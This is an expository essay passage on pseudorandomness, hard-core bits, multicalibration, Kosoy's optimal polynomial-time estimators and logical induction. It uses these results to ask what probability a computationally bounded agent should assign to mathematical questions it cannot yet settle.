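Looking patternless is a much weaker property than pseudorandomness. The binary digits of √5 have no obvious pattern, but Ravi Kannan, Arjen Lenstra and László Lovász found a fast algorithm that identifies such a number from a long enough run of its digits and then continues the expansion. Their method works for roots of polynomials with whole-number coefficients, and pi is not one. But pi has no secret seed, so any test with enough time to compute its digits can distinguish them from random ones. The digits can be called pseudorandom only if the tests get less time than the generator, as in Noam Nisan and Avi Wigderson's version of the theory, which is useless for ciphers but suits this case. Nobody has proved that the digits of pi are pseudorandom in this sense.

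### A fixed bit that no fast forecaster can call

Pseudorandom generators can be built from one-way functions, which are fast to compute but infeasible to invert. If f is a one-way function and someone picks a random k-bit input x and reveals only f(x), every fast algorithm has a negligible chance of finding any input that gives the same output. The usual candidate for a one-way function is multiplying two large primes.

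A one-way function can still leak part of its input. For example, one function raises 2 to a given exponent and returns the remainder after division by a prime p. If p is 11, the exponent 7 gives the output 7, since 2⁷ is 128. Cryptographers have long assumed that recovering the exponent is infeasible when p is very large. But anyone can quickly tell whether the exponent is odd or even by raising the output to the power (p − 1)/2 and taking the remainder again. An even exponent would give 1, but here 7⁵ leaves remainder 10, so the exponent is odd.

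A hard-core bit of a function f is a yes-or-no property of x that is easy to compute from x but that no fast algorithm can guess from f(x) with a success rate noticeably above one half. In 1989 Oded Goldreich and Leonid Levin showed how to get one from any one-way function. In their construction, the observer sees f(x) and a random string r of the same length as x, and the hard-core bit is whether x has an odd number of 1s in the positions where r has a 1. If x is 1011 and r is 0110, the relevant positions are the second and third, where x has 0 and 1, so the answer is yes.

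The proof turns an algorithm that guesses well into a method for inverting f. If a fast algorithm were always correct, its output for an r with a single 1 in the first position would be the first bit of x, and moving the 1 along would recover all k bits of x in k queries. If the algorithm is right only 51% of the time, the inverter has to combine its outputs for many related choices of r. This produces a list of on the order of 10,000 candidates for x, and the inverter can compute f on each one to see which matches the known value f(x).

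If f never gives the same output for two inputs, f(x) and r together determine the bit, so an observer who sees both has all the relevant information. Yet the best fast forecast is 1/2. The Brier score shows why. A forecaster who gives probability p to a fair coin landing 1 has an expected penalty of ½(1 − p)² + ½p², which equals ¼ + (p − ½)². The expected penalty is therefore 0.25 for a forecast of 50% and 0.26 for a forecast of 60%. If some fast forecaster averaged 0.24 on hard-core bits, calculating its penalty would be a fast way to tell those bits from coin tosses, and Yao's argument would turn that test into a way to guess the bits correctly more than half the time.

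One can also use hard-core bits to build pseudorandom generators. If the one-way function f permutes the k-bit strings, it is enough to apply f repeatedly and output a hard-core bit each time. Johan Håstad, Impagliazzo, Levin and Michael Luby extended this result to all one-way functions. The converse also holds, so pseudorandom generators exist if and only if one-way functions do.

### From hard-core bits to ordinary questions

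Cryptographers design hard-core bits to be unpredictable on every kind of input. With most mathematical questions, a fast algorithm gets many cases right and some wrong. Russell Impagliazzo's hardcore lemma of 1995, which Thomas Holenstein later sharpened, describes where the errors lie. Suppose a function gives a yes-or-no answer on 10,000 inputs and every fast algorithm gets at least 1,000 of them wrong. One might expect each algorithm to fail on a different tenth. By the lemma, there is a single set of about 2,000 inputs on which every fast algorithm does hardly better than tossing a coin. The set could not in general be larger, since guessing at random on 2,000 inputs already produces only 1,000 errors. (The algorithms that fail on the whole collection have to be somewhat more powerful than those that fail on the hard set.)

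An agent may not be able to tell which inputs are in the hard set. Suppose the set contains 20% of inputs, and the agent has an algorithm that is always right outside it and right half the time inside it. If the agent can recognise the set, it should have 50% confidence in its answers there and be certain of the rest. If it cannot, it should have 90% confidence in every answer. Both policies are calibrated, but the first has a Brier score of 0.05 and the second has a score of 0.09, where lower is better.

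Casacuberta, Dwork and Vadhan (2024), in *Complexity-Theoretic Implications of Multicalibration*, prove a stronger result that doesn't assume the function is hard. They start from a theorem about multicalibrated forecasters that Hébert-Johnson, Kim, Reingold and Rothblum proved in research on the fairness of prediction algorithms. A forecaster is multicalibrated when its forecasts are calibrated both overall and on every group that a chosen class of simple tests can pick out. For any function g with values 0 and 1, any distribution over its inputs, any class of tests and any tolerance ε, a simple rule splits the inputs into a number of pieces proportional to 1/ε. On each piece that is not too small, the tests cannot distinguish g from a biased coin that comes up 1 as often as g does on that piece.

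In symbols, every test f must satisfy

|E[f(x) · (g(x) − v)]| ≤ ε,

where E is the average over the inputs x in the piece, and f(x) is 1 if the test accepts x and 0 otherwise. Suppose a piece has 10,000 inputs, 30% of them with the answer yes, and a test accepts 2,000 of them. A coin would give about 600 yes answers among those 2,000. With ε at 0.01, the true number may differ from that by at most 100, so between 25% and 35% of the accepted inputs are yeses. A test that accepts only 50 inputs can never break the limit, whatever their answers.

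Casacuberta and colleagues then find a hard set inside every piece of reasonable size. The hard set's share of the piece is twice the share of yes answers or twice the share of no answers, whichever is smaller. If 30% of a piece's answers are yes, its hard set covers about 60% of it. One can picture the answers as fair coin flips on those inputs and a fixed "no" on the other 40%, with the tests unable to locate the boundary. If the function is easy for the tests, the answers within each piece are nearly all yes or nearly all no, and the hard sets almost vanish. If every fast algorithm errs on at least 10% of inputs, the hard sets from all the pieces together cover the 20% of inputs given by Impagliazzo's lemma.

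The theorem is the strongest formal support for the number claim because it produces a forecast for any yes-or-no function, however complicated. The forecast depends on what the tests can detect, not on the agent's preferences. For example, an agent that forecasts 60% on a piece where 10% of the answers are yes fails the simplest possible test, which accepts everything.

If two forecasting rules, h₁ and h₂, both pass every test, their disagreement is also limited, provided the observer has enough computing power to compare them. Suppose h₁ − h₂ is itself one of the tests. Then the averages of (h₁ − h₂)(g − h₁) and (h₁ − h₂)(g − h₂) are both within ε of zero. Subtracting the first from the second leaves the average of (h₁ − h₂)², so the average squared disagreement is at most 2ε. With a tolerance of ε = 0.0001, the rules typically differ by no more than about 1.4 percentage points.

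### What the forecast still depends on

The number plate 7614829 shows how much the choice of tests and tolerance can matter. If each test checks divisibility by one prime, we can split off the multiples of 2, then of 3, and so on. With ε at 0.01, we can stop after 43. One piece then contains the numbers with a prime factor up to 43, none of which is prime, and the other contains the rest, of which about 44.5% are prime. Multiples of 47 make up 1/47 of the second piece and include no primes, but ignoring this creates an error of only about 0.0095, which is within the tolerance. The plate is in the second piece, so its forecast is 44.5%. With ε at 0.001, the splitting has to continue past 271, which divides 7614829, so the forecast becomes 0%.

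Both forecasts meet the definition they were designed to meet. The two rules can disagree about the plate because the theorem constrains only averages, and because a rule that passes the tests is usually more complex than any of the tests. The construction may use the tests a number of times proportional to 1/ε², so an observer who can run only single tests may not be able to compare h₁ and h₂.

The input distribution matters just as much, since changing it changes the share of primes in every piece. The theorem also gives no guarantee for very small pieces. We can make their combined share as small as we like, but a particular question may still fall in one of them. The single-question objection therefore still applies, though it matters little for an agent that faces many questions from a known source.

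An agent might have enough computing power to apply a good rule for assigning probabilities but not enough to find one. Casacuberta and colleagues count only the computation needed to apply the rule, and write the bias of each piece into the program. They note that learning such a rule from examples can be infeasible even when the function itself is easy to compute.

### Forecasts that an inspector cannot refute

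*Outcome Indistinguishability* (Dwork, Kim and colleagues, 2020) applies the same ideas to events such as a patient's survival. It compares pairs of a person and their actual outcome with pairs of a person and an outcome generated by tossing a coin weighted by the forecast probability for that person. The forecasts are outcome indistinguishable if no test in a chosen class can separate the two kinds of pair by more than a small margin. In one of the paper's examples, every outcome is fixed in advance, half of them yes and half no, but no efficient observer can tell which cases are which. Forecasting 1/2 for everyone is then the best computationally feasible forecast, and the observer would not notice if fair coin tosses decided the outcomes instead.

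In that example, the observer cannot tell from outcomes alone whether its uncertainty comes from chance, missing facts or a calculation it cannot finish. The distinction between logical and empirical uncertainty still matters for deciding what to do next, but it need not change the probability the observer assigns.

How good a forecaster has to be depends on what its critics can inspect. Dwork and colleagues imagine a medical board auditing a survival program, with four levels of access:

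| What the board sees | What the forecasts must satisfy |
|---|---|
| Patients and outcomes | Correct averages on each group that the tests pick out |
| Also the forecast for each sampled patient | Multicalibration |
| Also the program's answers about any other patient | More than multicalibration |
| Also the program's code | The strictest condition of the four |

At the first two levels, a forecaster needs to be only about 1/ε² times as large as the tests. At the other two, under plausible assumptions about hardness, no fixed power of the tests' size and 1/ε can bound the forecaster's size. A forecast that withstands a critic who sees the track record may fail against one who can read the program and search for its mistakes. On this theory, "the right probability" depends on what the critic can access as well as on the critic's computing power.

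### Measuring the missing computation

Entropy is Shannon's measure, in bits, of how unpredictable a source is. A source has pseudoentropy if it looks more unpredictable to fast observers than it is. Hu and Vadhan (2025), in *Generalized and Unified Equivalences between Hardness and Pseudoentropy*, connect pseudoentropy to the difficulty of guessing. Suppose the answer to a question is a four-bit string, so there are 16 possibilities, and no fast algorithm can name the right one more than a quarter of the time. Fast tests then cannot distinguish the answer from one that even an unlimited guesser could name at most a quarter of the time. The reverse also holds. Yao's equivalence is the case in which no fast algorithm can name the answer more than one time in 16.

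Hu and Vadhan also prove that the best efficient forecast matches the most random distribution that fast tests cannot distinguish from the truth. This gives a computational justification for the principle of insufficient reason, because the agent should spread its probability as evenly as possible except where a fast test reveals unevenness. The same forecast works for a whole family of entropy measures, including those that correspond to the Brier score and the logarithmic score, another common penalty for bad forecasts. An agent therefore need not know which of the two scores someone will use to grade it. However, no single forecast passes every polynomial-time test. For each limit on the tests there is a suitable forecaster, which may need more time than the tests do.

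Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, count what an observer cannot predict separately from what it can learn. Among all programs that assign probabilities to data within a time limit T, they choose the program P that minimises

(length of P in bits) + (average of log₂ 1/P(x)).

The first term, the length of the best program, is the epiplexity, which measures the structure that an observer with this time limit can extract. The second term, the average number of bits needed to record the data with the best program's help, is the time-bounded entropy. Fair coin tosses have high time-bounded entropy and very low epiplexity, because the best program for them is a tiny one that treats all strings alike. A source that produces only 010101… or 101010… is low in both.

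A generator can turn a random 256-bit seed into a million bits. The output has only 256 bits of Shannon entropy, since the seed determines all of it. Finzi and colleagues prove that the output's time-bounded entropy for polynomial-time observers is nearly a million bits, and that its epiplexity is close to constant. Nearly all the apparent randomness comes from the observer's limited computation.

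Penalizing program length also discourages hard-coding. Storing the answer to a yes-or-no question adds about one bit to the program and removes about one bit of surprise compared with a forecast of 50%, so the total hardly changes. But like instance complexity, the measure depends on the programming language, so it is useful mainly for large bodies of data. Finzi and colleagues also estimate both quantities by training neural networks.

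### Nobody has proved that the hard problems are hard

The main objection to this is that no one has proved that one-way functions exist. According to benwr (2026), in *Some background on the possibility of an impending cryptographic disaster*, there are only problems that are easy to pose and that people suspect are hard to solve.

The suspicion is tied to P versus NP, the question of whether every problem whose solutions are fast to check is also fast to solve. A proposed inverse of f is fast to check by computing f on it. So if P equals NP, every such function has a fast inversion algorithm, and no pseudorandom generators of the kind described above exist. P versus NP was still open on 3 December 2026, when *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown*, a post on Lance Fortnow and Bill Gasarch's blog Computational Complexity, warned readers not to expect AI to settle it soon.

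Even a proof that P differs from NP might not be enough, because a problem can be hard in the worst case and easy on average. In the 1990s Miklós Ajtai connected the two cases for problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. He showed that an algorithm for random instances of one lattice problem would also solve the worst instances of a related one, though nobody has proved that those worst instances are hard.

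Pseudorandomness may be one reason such proofs are scarce. Alexander Razborov and Steven Rudich showed that if pseudorandom functions exist, a broad and natural style of argument cannot prove that these problems are hard. Some proofs of hardness do exist, including a major one from November 2026. It concerns the permanent of an n × n table, which is the sum of all products that take one entry from each row and column. Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) explains that Anthropic proved no method limited to additions and multiplications can compute the permanent in a polynomial number of steps. But that result is about computing one formula exactly, and it does not provide a one-way function.

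Experts can also be badly wrong about what is hard. Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, recalls that for decades many theorists were extremely confident that multiplying two n × n matrices takes roughly n² steps for large n. In November 2026 OpenAI proved that the correct exponent is 9/4, so the problem is harder than the theorists believed.

On 5 December 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that, while testing unreleased models, their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They named no algorithms and withheld their methods. They said that the findings posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the newer US standards, which are designed to resist quantum computers. They wrote that the weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics and "have always existed". A week earlier, Aaronson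 (2026) had written in *Every call* that it would be astonishing luck if every current protocol survived the new AI mathematicians unharmed.

Suppose one of these weaknesses lets a fast algorithm predict a bit that everyone had treated as a coin toss. (The companies have not disclosed whether any of them is that serious.) If the right probability depends on what any possible fast algorithm could detect, 50% was never right, even when no one could have known better. If it depends on the algorithms an agent has or could reasonably find, 50% was right until the discovery. The second reading is closer to what an agent can act on, but it weakens the number claim, because the right probability can then differ between two agents with the same computing budget if one knows a better method.

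The agent's doubt about hardness is mostly logical uncertainty, since whether a fast algorithm exists is a mathematical question. Cryptographers estimate the answer from a track record. According to Anthropic and OpenAI, people come to trust a system after it survives repeated attempts to break it. This is sensible evidence, but using it requires judging which past systems are comparable, and the old record becomes less informative as mathematicians, human or artificial, get stronger.

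Such doubt often doesn't change the forecast. An agent that thinks there is a 30% chance that an unknown fast method can predict a hard-core bit should still give each value a probability of 50%, because it doesn't know which value the method would predict. The doubt matters when the agent deals with someone who may already have the method. A stranger who offers even odds on the bit might know the answer, just as the friend with the number plate might have factored the number.

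Parts of the theory do not depend on unproved hardness assumptions. Yao's equivalence and the splitting theorem hold whether or not one-way functions exist. If one-way functions do not exist, fast observers may be able to answer many questions that now look like coin tosses, and the pieces containing those questions will have biases near 0 or 1. Nisan also constructed generators that need no such assumption, provided that the observer has very little memory. For an observer with an ordinary computer, the theorems derive a probability from a hardness assumption that remains unproved.

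## The best probabilities a fast algorithm can assign

A forecaster can judge a method of assigning probabilities by asking whether any other fast method forecasts the same questions noticeably better. The test doesn't require knowing how hard the questions are. Kosoy turns it into a definition. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that helped fund the work, presented it in *New paper* (2016) as a new framework for reasoning under logical uncertainty.

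### Least average error

Kosoy begins with ordinary uncertainty. Suppose someone rolls a die and tells an observer only whether the result is odd or even. Probability theory prescribes a guess of 3 for odd and 4 for even, which gives the smallest average squared error of any guess that depends only on what the observer heard. Kosoy keeps the squared error but requires the guess to beat everything that a fast algorithm can compute, rather than everything that depends only on the observer's information.

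The questions come from a distributional decision problem (D, L), where Dᵏ draws questions x of size k and L contains the questions whose answer is yes. Let f(x) be 1 for yes and 0 for no. An algorithm P that runs in time polynomial in k is an optimal polynomial-time estimator if, for every other such algorithm Q, there is a negligible function ε(k) with

E[(P(x) − f(x))²] ≤ E[(Q(x) − f(x))²] + ε(k),

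where E is the average over questions drawn from Dᵏ. Both averages are Brier scores, so P's score may exceed that of any fast rival by no more than a negligible amount.

In average-case complexity theory, an algorithm solves a problem only if it gives the exact answer to nearly every question, which amounts to having a negligible Brier score. Kosoy's standard is weaker and requires only that the score be close to the best a fast algorithm can attain. If one-way functions exist, a forecast can meet Kosoy's standard without solving the problem. For example, a constant forecast of 1/2 for a hard-core bit scores 0.25 at every size, but it is optimal because no fast algorithm does noticeably better.

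The example of the number plate 7614829 doesn't strictly fit the definition, because primality has a polynomial-time test, so an optimal estimator has to be nearly certain about almost all large numbers. Kosoy suggests one could restore the example by allowing only algorithms that many processors can finish extremely quickly in parallel.

An optimal estimator can give probability 0 to a true statement, as long as it does so rarely, because the squared error of a forecast is at most 1. A logarithmic penalty would be infinite for that mistake, but Kosoy says that using one creates other difficulties.

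### Why an optimal estimator is calibrated

Suppose that, at every question size, P assigns a probability of 80% to "yes" on a tenth of the questions, but the answer is yes for only 60% of them. P's average penalty on these questions is 0.6 × 0.2² + 0.4 × 0.8² = 0.28. A second algorithm could run P and assign 60% whenever P assigns 80%. Its average penalty on the same questions is 0.6 × 0.4² + 0.4 × 0.6² = 0.24. The reduction is 0.04 on a tenth of the questions, or 0.004 overall, and it doesn't shrink as the questions get larger. The second algorithm is almost as fast as P, so P was not optimal.

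If P is wrong by b on average over a group that makes up a share α of the questions, correcting it lowers the mean squared error by αb². No correction can lower that error by more than ε, so b is at most √(ε/α). If ε is 0.0001, P can be wrong by an average of at most about 3 percentage points over a tenth of the questions and 32 points over a thousandth of them. The bound sets no limit for a group containing a ten-thousandth of them. Kosoy proves a bound of this form for any group that a fast algorithm can recognise, which makes an optimal estimator approximately multicalibrated.

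The correcting algorithm needs the amount of the correction. If P is 20 points too high at every size, a programmer can write "subtract 20" into the algorithm. One fixed correction won't work if P is too high at some sizes and too low at others, in no pattern that a fast algorithm can compute. Kosoy's theorem therefore allows advice strings, which are notes that an algorithm receives for each size k, the same for every question of that size. A note whose length grows like the logarithm of k has about 10 bits at size 1,000, enough to record a correction to the nearest tenth of a percentage point.

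A similar argument applies to any fast rule S with values between −1 and 1. If the average of (P − f) × S is δ, replacing P with P − δS lowers the Brier score by at least δ². So if no rival can improve on P by more than 0.0001, δ is at most 0.01. Kosoy describes this as a game against an adversary who sees each forecast and tries to predict whether it is too high or too low. The orthogonality condition requires δ to be negligible for every such S. This condition is slightly stronger than optimality, and most of the theorems about combining estimators assume it.

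### Sums, products and conditions

Let N be the product of two random 150-digit primes, and suppose that 25% is the optimal forecast for "the smaller factor ends in 3" and also for "the smaller factor ends in 7". Then the sum, 50%, is the optimal forecast for "the smaller factor ends in 3 or 7". The error of the sum is the sum of the errors, so a fast rule that can't detect a pattern in either error can't detect one in the total. Kosoy's theorem on such sums requires the orthogonality condition, the same distribution for both questions, and answers that are never both yes.

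The probabilities of two claims can be multiplied only when the claims are independent. If M is another product of two random primes, chosen separately from those of N, the chance that the smaller factors of M and N both end in 3 should be 1/4 × 1/4 = 1/16. But the last digits of N's own two factors are linked by the last digit of N. If N ends in 9, they must be 1 and 9, 9 and 1, 3 and 3, or 7 and 7. These are about equally likely, so the right forecast that both factors end in 3 is 1/4.

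Kosoy proves the product rule for one situation but doesn't define independence in general. The first answer must depend on only part of the question, and a fast algorithm given that part must be able to generate random complete questions containing it, along with their second answers. Learning the second answer then doesn't help with the first, because the algorithm could have generated equally useful information itself. M and N qualify, since anyone can pick two primes, multiply them and know the factors. MacFie points out that if a proof relies on a hundred independent lemmas, each 99% likely to be right, the whole proof is only 37% likely to be right.

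Two natural ways to estimate the probability of A given B are to divide an estimate for "A and B" by an estimate for B, or to build a new estimator using only questions for which B is true. Kosoy proves that the two methods agree on average, within an error inversely proportional to the share of questions for which B is true. If B is true for one question in a thousand, the permitted error is a thousand times larger than if B were true for all of them.

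Optimal estimates also help with reasoning from a mathematical falsehood, which led Bloom and Demski's agent to infer that it would win a billion dollars. Let B be the statement "this hard-core bit is 1", and let a ticket pay a dollar if B is true. The rule "the ticket pays a dollar" is exactly right wherever B is true, so it is an optimal estimate conditional on B. Kosoy proves that if the estimated probability of B never falls far below the actual share of cases where B is true, all optimal estimates conditional on B nearly agree, even in cases where B is false. An agent can therefore suppose that the bit is 1 when it is really 0, and value the ticket at about a dollar rather than a billion. This guarantee does not extend to falsehoods that the agent can easily recognise.

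If two estimators meet the orthogonality condition for the same problem, their average squared difference is negligible. This supports the number claim for a population of questions, but the two estimators can still disagree widely about a particular question, as multicalibrated forecasts can.

Rewording a question can change the optimal forecast even when the answer stays the same. A hard-core bit of a one-way function f is easy to compute from x, but the optimal forecast given only f(x) is 1/2. Kosoy's theorems about translating one problem into another therefore require that a fast algorithm, given a translated question, can approximately sample at random from the original questions that lead to it.

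### When an optimal estimator exists

Kosoy's definition of an optimal estimator may exclude the natural forecast for remote digits of pi. Suppose the only question of size k is whether the 2ᵏ-th digit of pi is odd. At k = 332, this is close to the googolth digit. A forecast of 50% seems right and has a penalty of 0.25. But one fast algorithm always assigns 100%, another always assigns 0%, and at every size one of the two has a penalty of 0. An optimal estimator's penalty can exceed either algorithm's by only a negligible amount, so it must get nearly every digit right once k is large. No known fast algorithm can do that. If none exists, this problem has no optimal estimator, and the 50% forecast doesn't qualify as one.

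The single-question objection applies here too, because there is only one question of each size. We can avoid it by drawing the position at random between 2ᵏ and 2ᵏ⁺¹. If half the digits in that range are odd, the rival that always says "odd" and the one that always says "even" both score 0.5, and 50% is optimal as long as no fast algorithm can predict the digits. Kosoy proves more generally that, without advice, problems whose answer depends only on the size have an optimal estimator only if a fast algorithm can solve them.

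With advice, one bit can store the answer for each size. Kosoy proves that with notes of logarithmic length, an optimal estimator exists for every distributional problem. In the proof, the note for each question size and time budget t is the short program that achieves the lowest Brier score within t steps, and the estimator runs that program. Kosoy suggests thinking of the notes as prepared in advance by a slow computation so that the estimator can answer quickly, but concedes that for some problems no computation could produce them. The theorem therefore doesn't give an agent a way to obtain the right probabilities.

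The theorem also uses a weaker standard than "negligible". A rival may take polynomially more time than the estimator, such as t² steps instead of t, and the extra time might help. But a program that always says 50% already scores 0.25, and no score falls below 0. As the budget goes from t to t², t⁴ and so on, the best attainable score can therefore drop by 0.05 or more at most five times. If ε(J, t) is the amount by which a rival beats the estimator on questions of size J with budget t, Kosoy requires

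Σ ε(J, t) / (t log t) ≤ C · log log p(J),

where the sum runs over all t from 2 up, C is a constant and p is a polynomial. Dividing by t log t gives each squaring of the budget about the same weight.

This standard does not sharply separate fast algorithms from slow ones. Kosoy shows that a problem that takes quasi-polynomial time to solve, such as J raised to the power log J, still counts as one on which an estimator can reach complete certainty. For J = 1,000, that is about 10³⁰ steps, compared with 10⁹ for an algorithm that takes J³.

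### Learning from solved examples

For some problems, an agent can find a good program by practising, without a note from outside. Kosoy's second existence theorem applies when a fast algorithm can generate random questions together with their answers, or with unbiased estimates of the answers. Kosoy compares this to an exam in which an examiner with no more computing power than the student multiplies two primes and asks for the factors, which the examiner already knows.

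The estimator works as follows:

1. It generates a set of solved examples.
2. It runs every sufficiently short program on all of them, for at most t steps each.
3. It keeps the program with the lowest average squared error.
4. It runs that program on the new question.

For t = 1,000,000, Kosoy's construction tests about a million programs, each at most 19 bits long, on 722 examples. This can take nearly 10¹⁵ steps. The total is polynomial in t, but 19 bits is less than three letters of ordinary text, so no interesting program is among the candidates. As t grows, every fixed program is eventually included. The number of examples grows only with the square of the maximum program length, but this is enough to make it unlikely that a bad program is chosen by chance. The estimator needs advice if and only if the generator does.

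Training a neural network on solved problems follows a similar outline. Engineers collect problems with known answers, adjust the network to lower its average penalty on them, and then use it on new problems. Part of the calibration argument also applies. If a simple correction to the network's probabilities would lower its penalty on new problems, training has missed an available improvement.

Kosoy's procedure searches by trying every short program, whereas training changes one network in small steps and isn't guaranteed to approach the best attainable score. If engineers then train the network for something other than accurate forecasts, such as users' approval, the argument gives no reason to expect calibration. Good forecasts also require examples that resemble the new questions. Published theorems cover only questions that somebody has settled, and a method that forecasts those well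 may do badly on open conjectures.

### Questions that someone else chooses

An estimator is optimal for a particular distribution, but Kosoy shows that, with enough advice, it remains optimal when a fast rule changes how much each question counts, for instance by ignoring all even numbers. The permitted error grows if the rule keeps only a small share of the questions. So an estimator for number plates would still work if friends chose their bets by a quick rule of thumb.

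A fast estimator would lose bets against someone who had already computed the answers, and sometimes an opponent can beat it without a slow computation. MacFie cites a result of Dan Gutfreund, Ronen Shaltiel and Amnon Ta-Shma about satisfiability, the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false to a logical formula's variables makes the formula true. Unless P equals NP, for every fast rule that prices bets on satisfiability, some fast trading rule makes more than a fixed profit at infinitely many question sizes. An estimator that is optimal for random formulas can therefore lose to someone who picks formulas to exploit its weaknesses.

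The definition is asymptotic, so it gives no guarantee for inputs of any particular size. An agent that has an optimal estimator often cannot show that the estimator is optimal, because for most problems of interest that would require a hardness proof that nobody has.

### Sentences without a settlement date

Kosoy is more doubtful about assigning probabilities to sentences that no calculation of known length will settle. A bet on the number plate pays out as soon as someone tests the number. A perfect number equals the sum of its smaller divisors, as 6 = 1 + 2 + 3. A bet that no odd number is perfect might never pay out, because a search may take arbitrarily long to find an odd perfect number if one exists, and no search can confirm that none does. A proof that none exists settles the bet only for people who are certain that the axioms are consistent. MacFie leaves out undecidable sentences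 for a similar reason, because the outcome of a bet on them is undefined.

A forum comment in the LessWrong discussion *questions of reasoning under logical uncertainty* proposes a way round this. For any length k, a sentence φ either has a proof of length at most k or does not. An agent can estimate the probability that φ has such a proof and the probability that its negation does, then divide the first estimate by the sum of the two. With estimates of 3% and 1%, φ gets a probability of 75%. As k grows, the result tends to 1 if φ is provable and to 0 if it is refutable, provided that the axioms are consistent. If φ is independent, neither φ nor its negation has a proof of any length, so both estimates should be 0 and the 75% reflects only the estimator's errors.

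Even when a conjecture is decidable, the theory can assign it a probability only as one of a population of questions. Goldbach's conjecture, for example, is that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. MacFie recalls the mathematician Doron Zeilberger's prediction that a paper around 2100 might announce that this conjecture is true with probability greater than 0.99999. An optimal estimator could produce such a figure only after someone had chosen a distribution of conjectures that includes Goldbach's.

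### Competing with fewer rivals

An obvious way to make optimality easier to attain is to compete with a few chosen methods instead of every fast algorithm. Christiano and colleagues study a condition very close to Kosoy's orthogonality. An estimator G of a mathematical quantity Y is accurate with respect to a predictor X if

E[(Y − G(Y)) · X] = 0,

where E is the average over a stated distribution of quantities. In Kosoy's condition, X could be the output of any bounded fast rule. Here it comes from a short list.

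The restriction makes some cases easy, such as the permanent of a matrix, for which ordinary linear regression finds an estimator that is accurate with respect to three predictors. But for the expected product of jointly normal random variables, even an accurate weighted combination of the predictors is hard to compute, and Christiano and colleagues conjecture that finding any accurate estimator is infeasible. They can efficiently find approximately accurate ones, but only under certain assumptions about the predictors. Kosoy's learning procedure also allows approximation, and it needs solved examples, which an agent facing a new kind of question may not have.

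## Logical induction and probabilities that no fast trader can exploit

Logical induction evaluates a forecaster against gamblers, who need no forecasts of their own, whereas Kosoy compares it with other forecasters. Garrabrant and colleagues consider only betting strategies that a fast algorithm can produce, and they prove that a computer program can set prices that none of these strategies can exploit.

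### Prices, proofs and traders

On each day n, the agent publishes a price Pₙ(φ), between 0 and 1 dollar, for every sentence φ of a formal language. A share of φ is worth a dollar if φ is true and nothing if φ is false. The agent must buy and sell at its own prices, so a price of 30 cents expresses a probability of 30%. The sequence of daily price lists is called a market. The agent may change a price from one day to the next just because it has had more time to compute.

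Proofs come from a deductive process, a program that releases a growing list of established sentences, Dₙ on day n. In the standard example, Dₙ contains every theorem of Peano arithmetic that has a proof of at most n characters. The agent receives only these sentences, without their meanings. If we number the sentences, the agent might learn one day that sentence 92305 or sentence 19666 is true.

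A trader is an algorithm that produces a new trading strategy each day. The strategy turns the prices so far into orders to buy and sell. On day n the trader has time polynomial in n, such as n³ steps. One simple trader compares the prices of φ and "not not φ", which mean the same thing. It buys some of the cheaper sentence and sells the same amount of the more expensive one, in proportion to the price gap. If the prices are 40 and 45 cents, it buys 0.05 of a share for 2 cents and sells 0.05 of a share for 2.25 cents. It keeps the quarter of a cent whether φ is true or false, and the trade doesn't depend on what φ is about.

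A trader's orders must vary continuously with the prices. Without this rule, a trader could exploit any price the agent set for some sentences. For example, a formal language can contain a sentence that is true exactly when its own price today is below 50 cents. A trader that bought this sentence below 50 cents and sold it otherwise would make money at any price. Under the rule, the trader's orders must reach zero somewhere between buying and selling, and the agent can set its price there. Given one such sentence for each day, a logical inductor's prices for them approach 50 cents so closely that no fast trader can tell which side they will fall on.

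### What counts as exploiting the market

The agent's opponents hold shares in sentences that nobody has proved or refuted, so the theory needs a way to value them. A world is an assignment of "true" or "false" to every sentence that respects "and", "or" and "not". It is plausible on day n if it makes everything in Dₙ true. Each plausible world puts a dollar value on a trader's cash and shares. A trader exploits the market if the set

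{ W(T₁ + … + Tₙ) : n = 1, 2, 3, …, and W is plausible on day n }

is bounded below but not above. Here Tᵢ is the trade on day i, and W(…) is the value of the accumulated trades in the world W. In other words, the trader risks a limited amount and its possible winnings have no limit.

Suppose the agent prices 1 + 1 = 2 at 50 cents every day, and the proof arrives on day 10. A trader that buys one share a day has spent $4.50 by day 9, and in some plausible worlds it has lost all of that money. On day 10 it owns ten shares that cost $5 and are worth $10. From then on it gains 50 cents a day forever, so it exploits the market.

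A trader can also profit from sentences that never pay out. Suppose Peano arithmetic can prove "φ or ψ" but cannot prove either sentence alone. The trader buys ten shares of φ at 20 cents and ten of ψ at 30 cents, for $5 in all. Until "φ or ψ" is proved, a plausible world can make both sentences false, so the trader may be down $5. Afterwards, every plausible world makes at least one true. If only one is true, the shares are worth $10 and the trader is up $5. If both are, the trader is up $15. An agent that left its prices at 20 and 30 cents would lose at least $5 every time the trader repeated the purchase. To prevent this, the agent must eventually set prices for φ and ψ that add up to at least a dollar.

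Neither φ nor ψ is ever proved. Garrabrant and colleagues value a whole portfolio in every world consistent with the proofs so far, so they can include undecidable sentences, which MacFie leaves out.

The logical induction criterion is that no polynomial-time trader exploits the market. A market that meets it is a logical inductor.

### How the agent sets its prices

Garrabrant and colleagues prove that logical inductors exist by constructing one. They list all the polynomial-time traders and give each a budget of b dollars, scaling down its orders whenever they could make it lose more than b dollars in a plausible world. A trading firm then adds up these orders. Trader k joins on day k, and its orders with budget b are weighted by 2^(−k−b). With these weights, the firm can never lose more than two dollars. If any trader on the list exploits the market, so does the firm, because it always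 holds a fixed fraction of that trader's portfolio.

The agent must now find prices at which the firm cannot win. Suppose there is only one sentence, and the firm orders 2 × (0.7 − x) shares at price x. It buys 0.4 of a share at 50 cents, sells 0.2 of a share at 80 cents and does nothing at 70 cents, so the agent sets the price at 70 cents. If the firm would buy at any price, the agent sets the price at a dollar, where buying cannot make a profit. For many sentences at once, Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that suitable prices exist, provided that the orders vary continuously with the prices. The agent searches for fractions close enough to those prices that the firm can gain at most 2⁻ⁿ dollars on day n in any world. This limits the firm's gain to 50 cents on the first day, 25 cents on the second, and less than a dollar in total.

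These figures also limit what each trader can win. From the day it joins, trader k with budget b can gain at most 3 × 2^(k+b) dollars. For trader 3 with a budget of $5, the limit is $768. For trader 100 with a budget of $10, it is about 4 × 10³³ dollars, so this trader can profit from the same mistake by the agent for a very long time.

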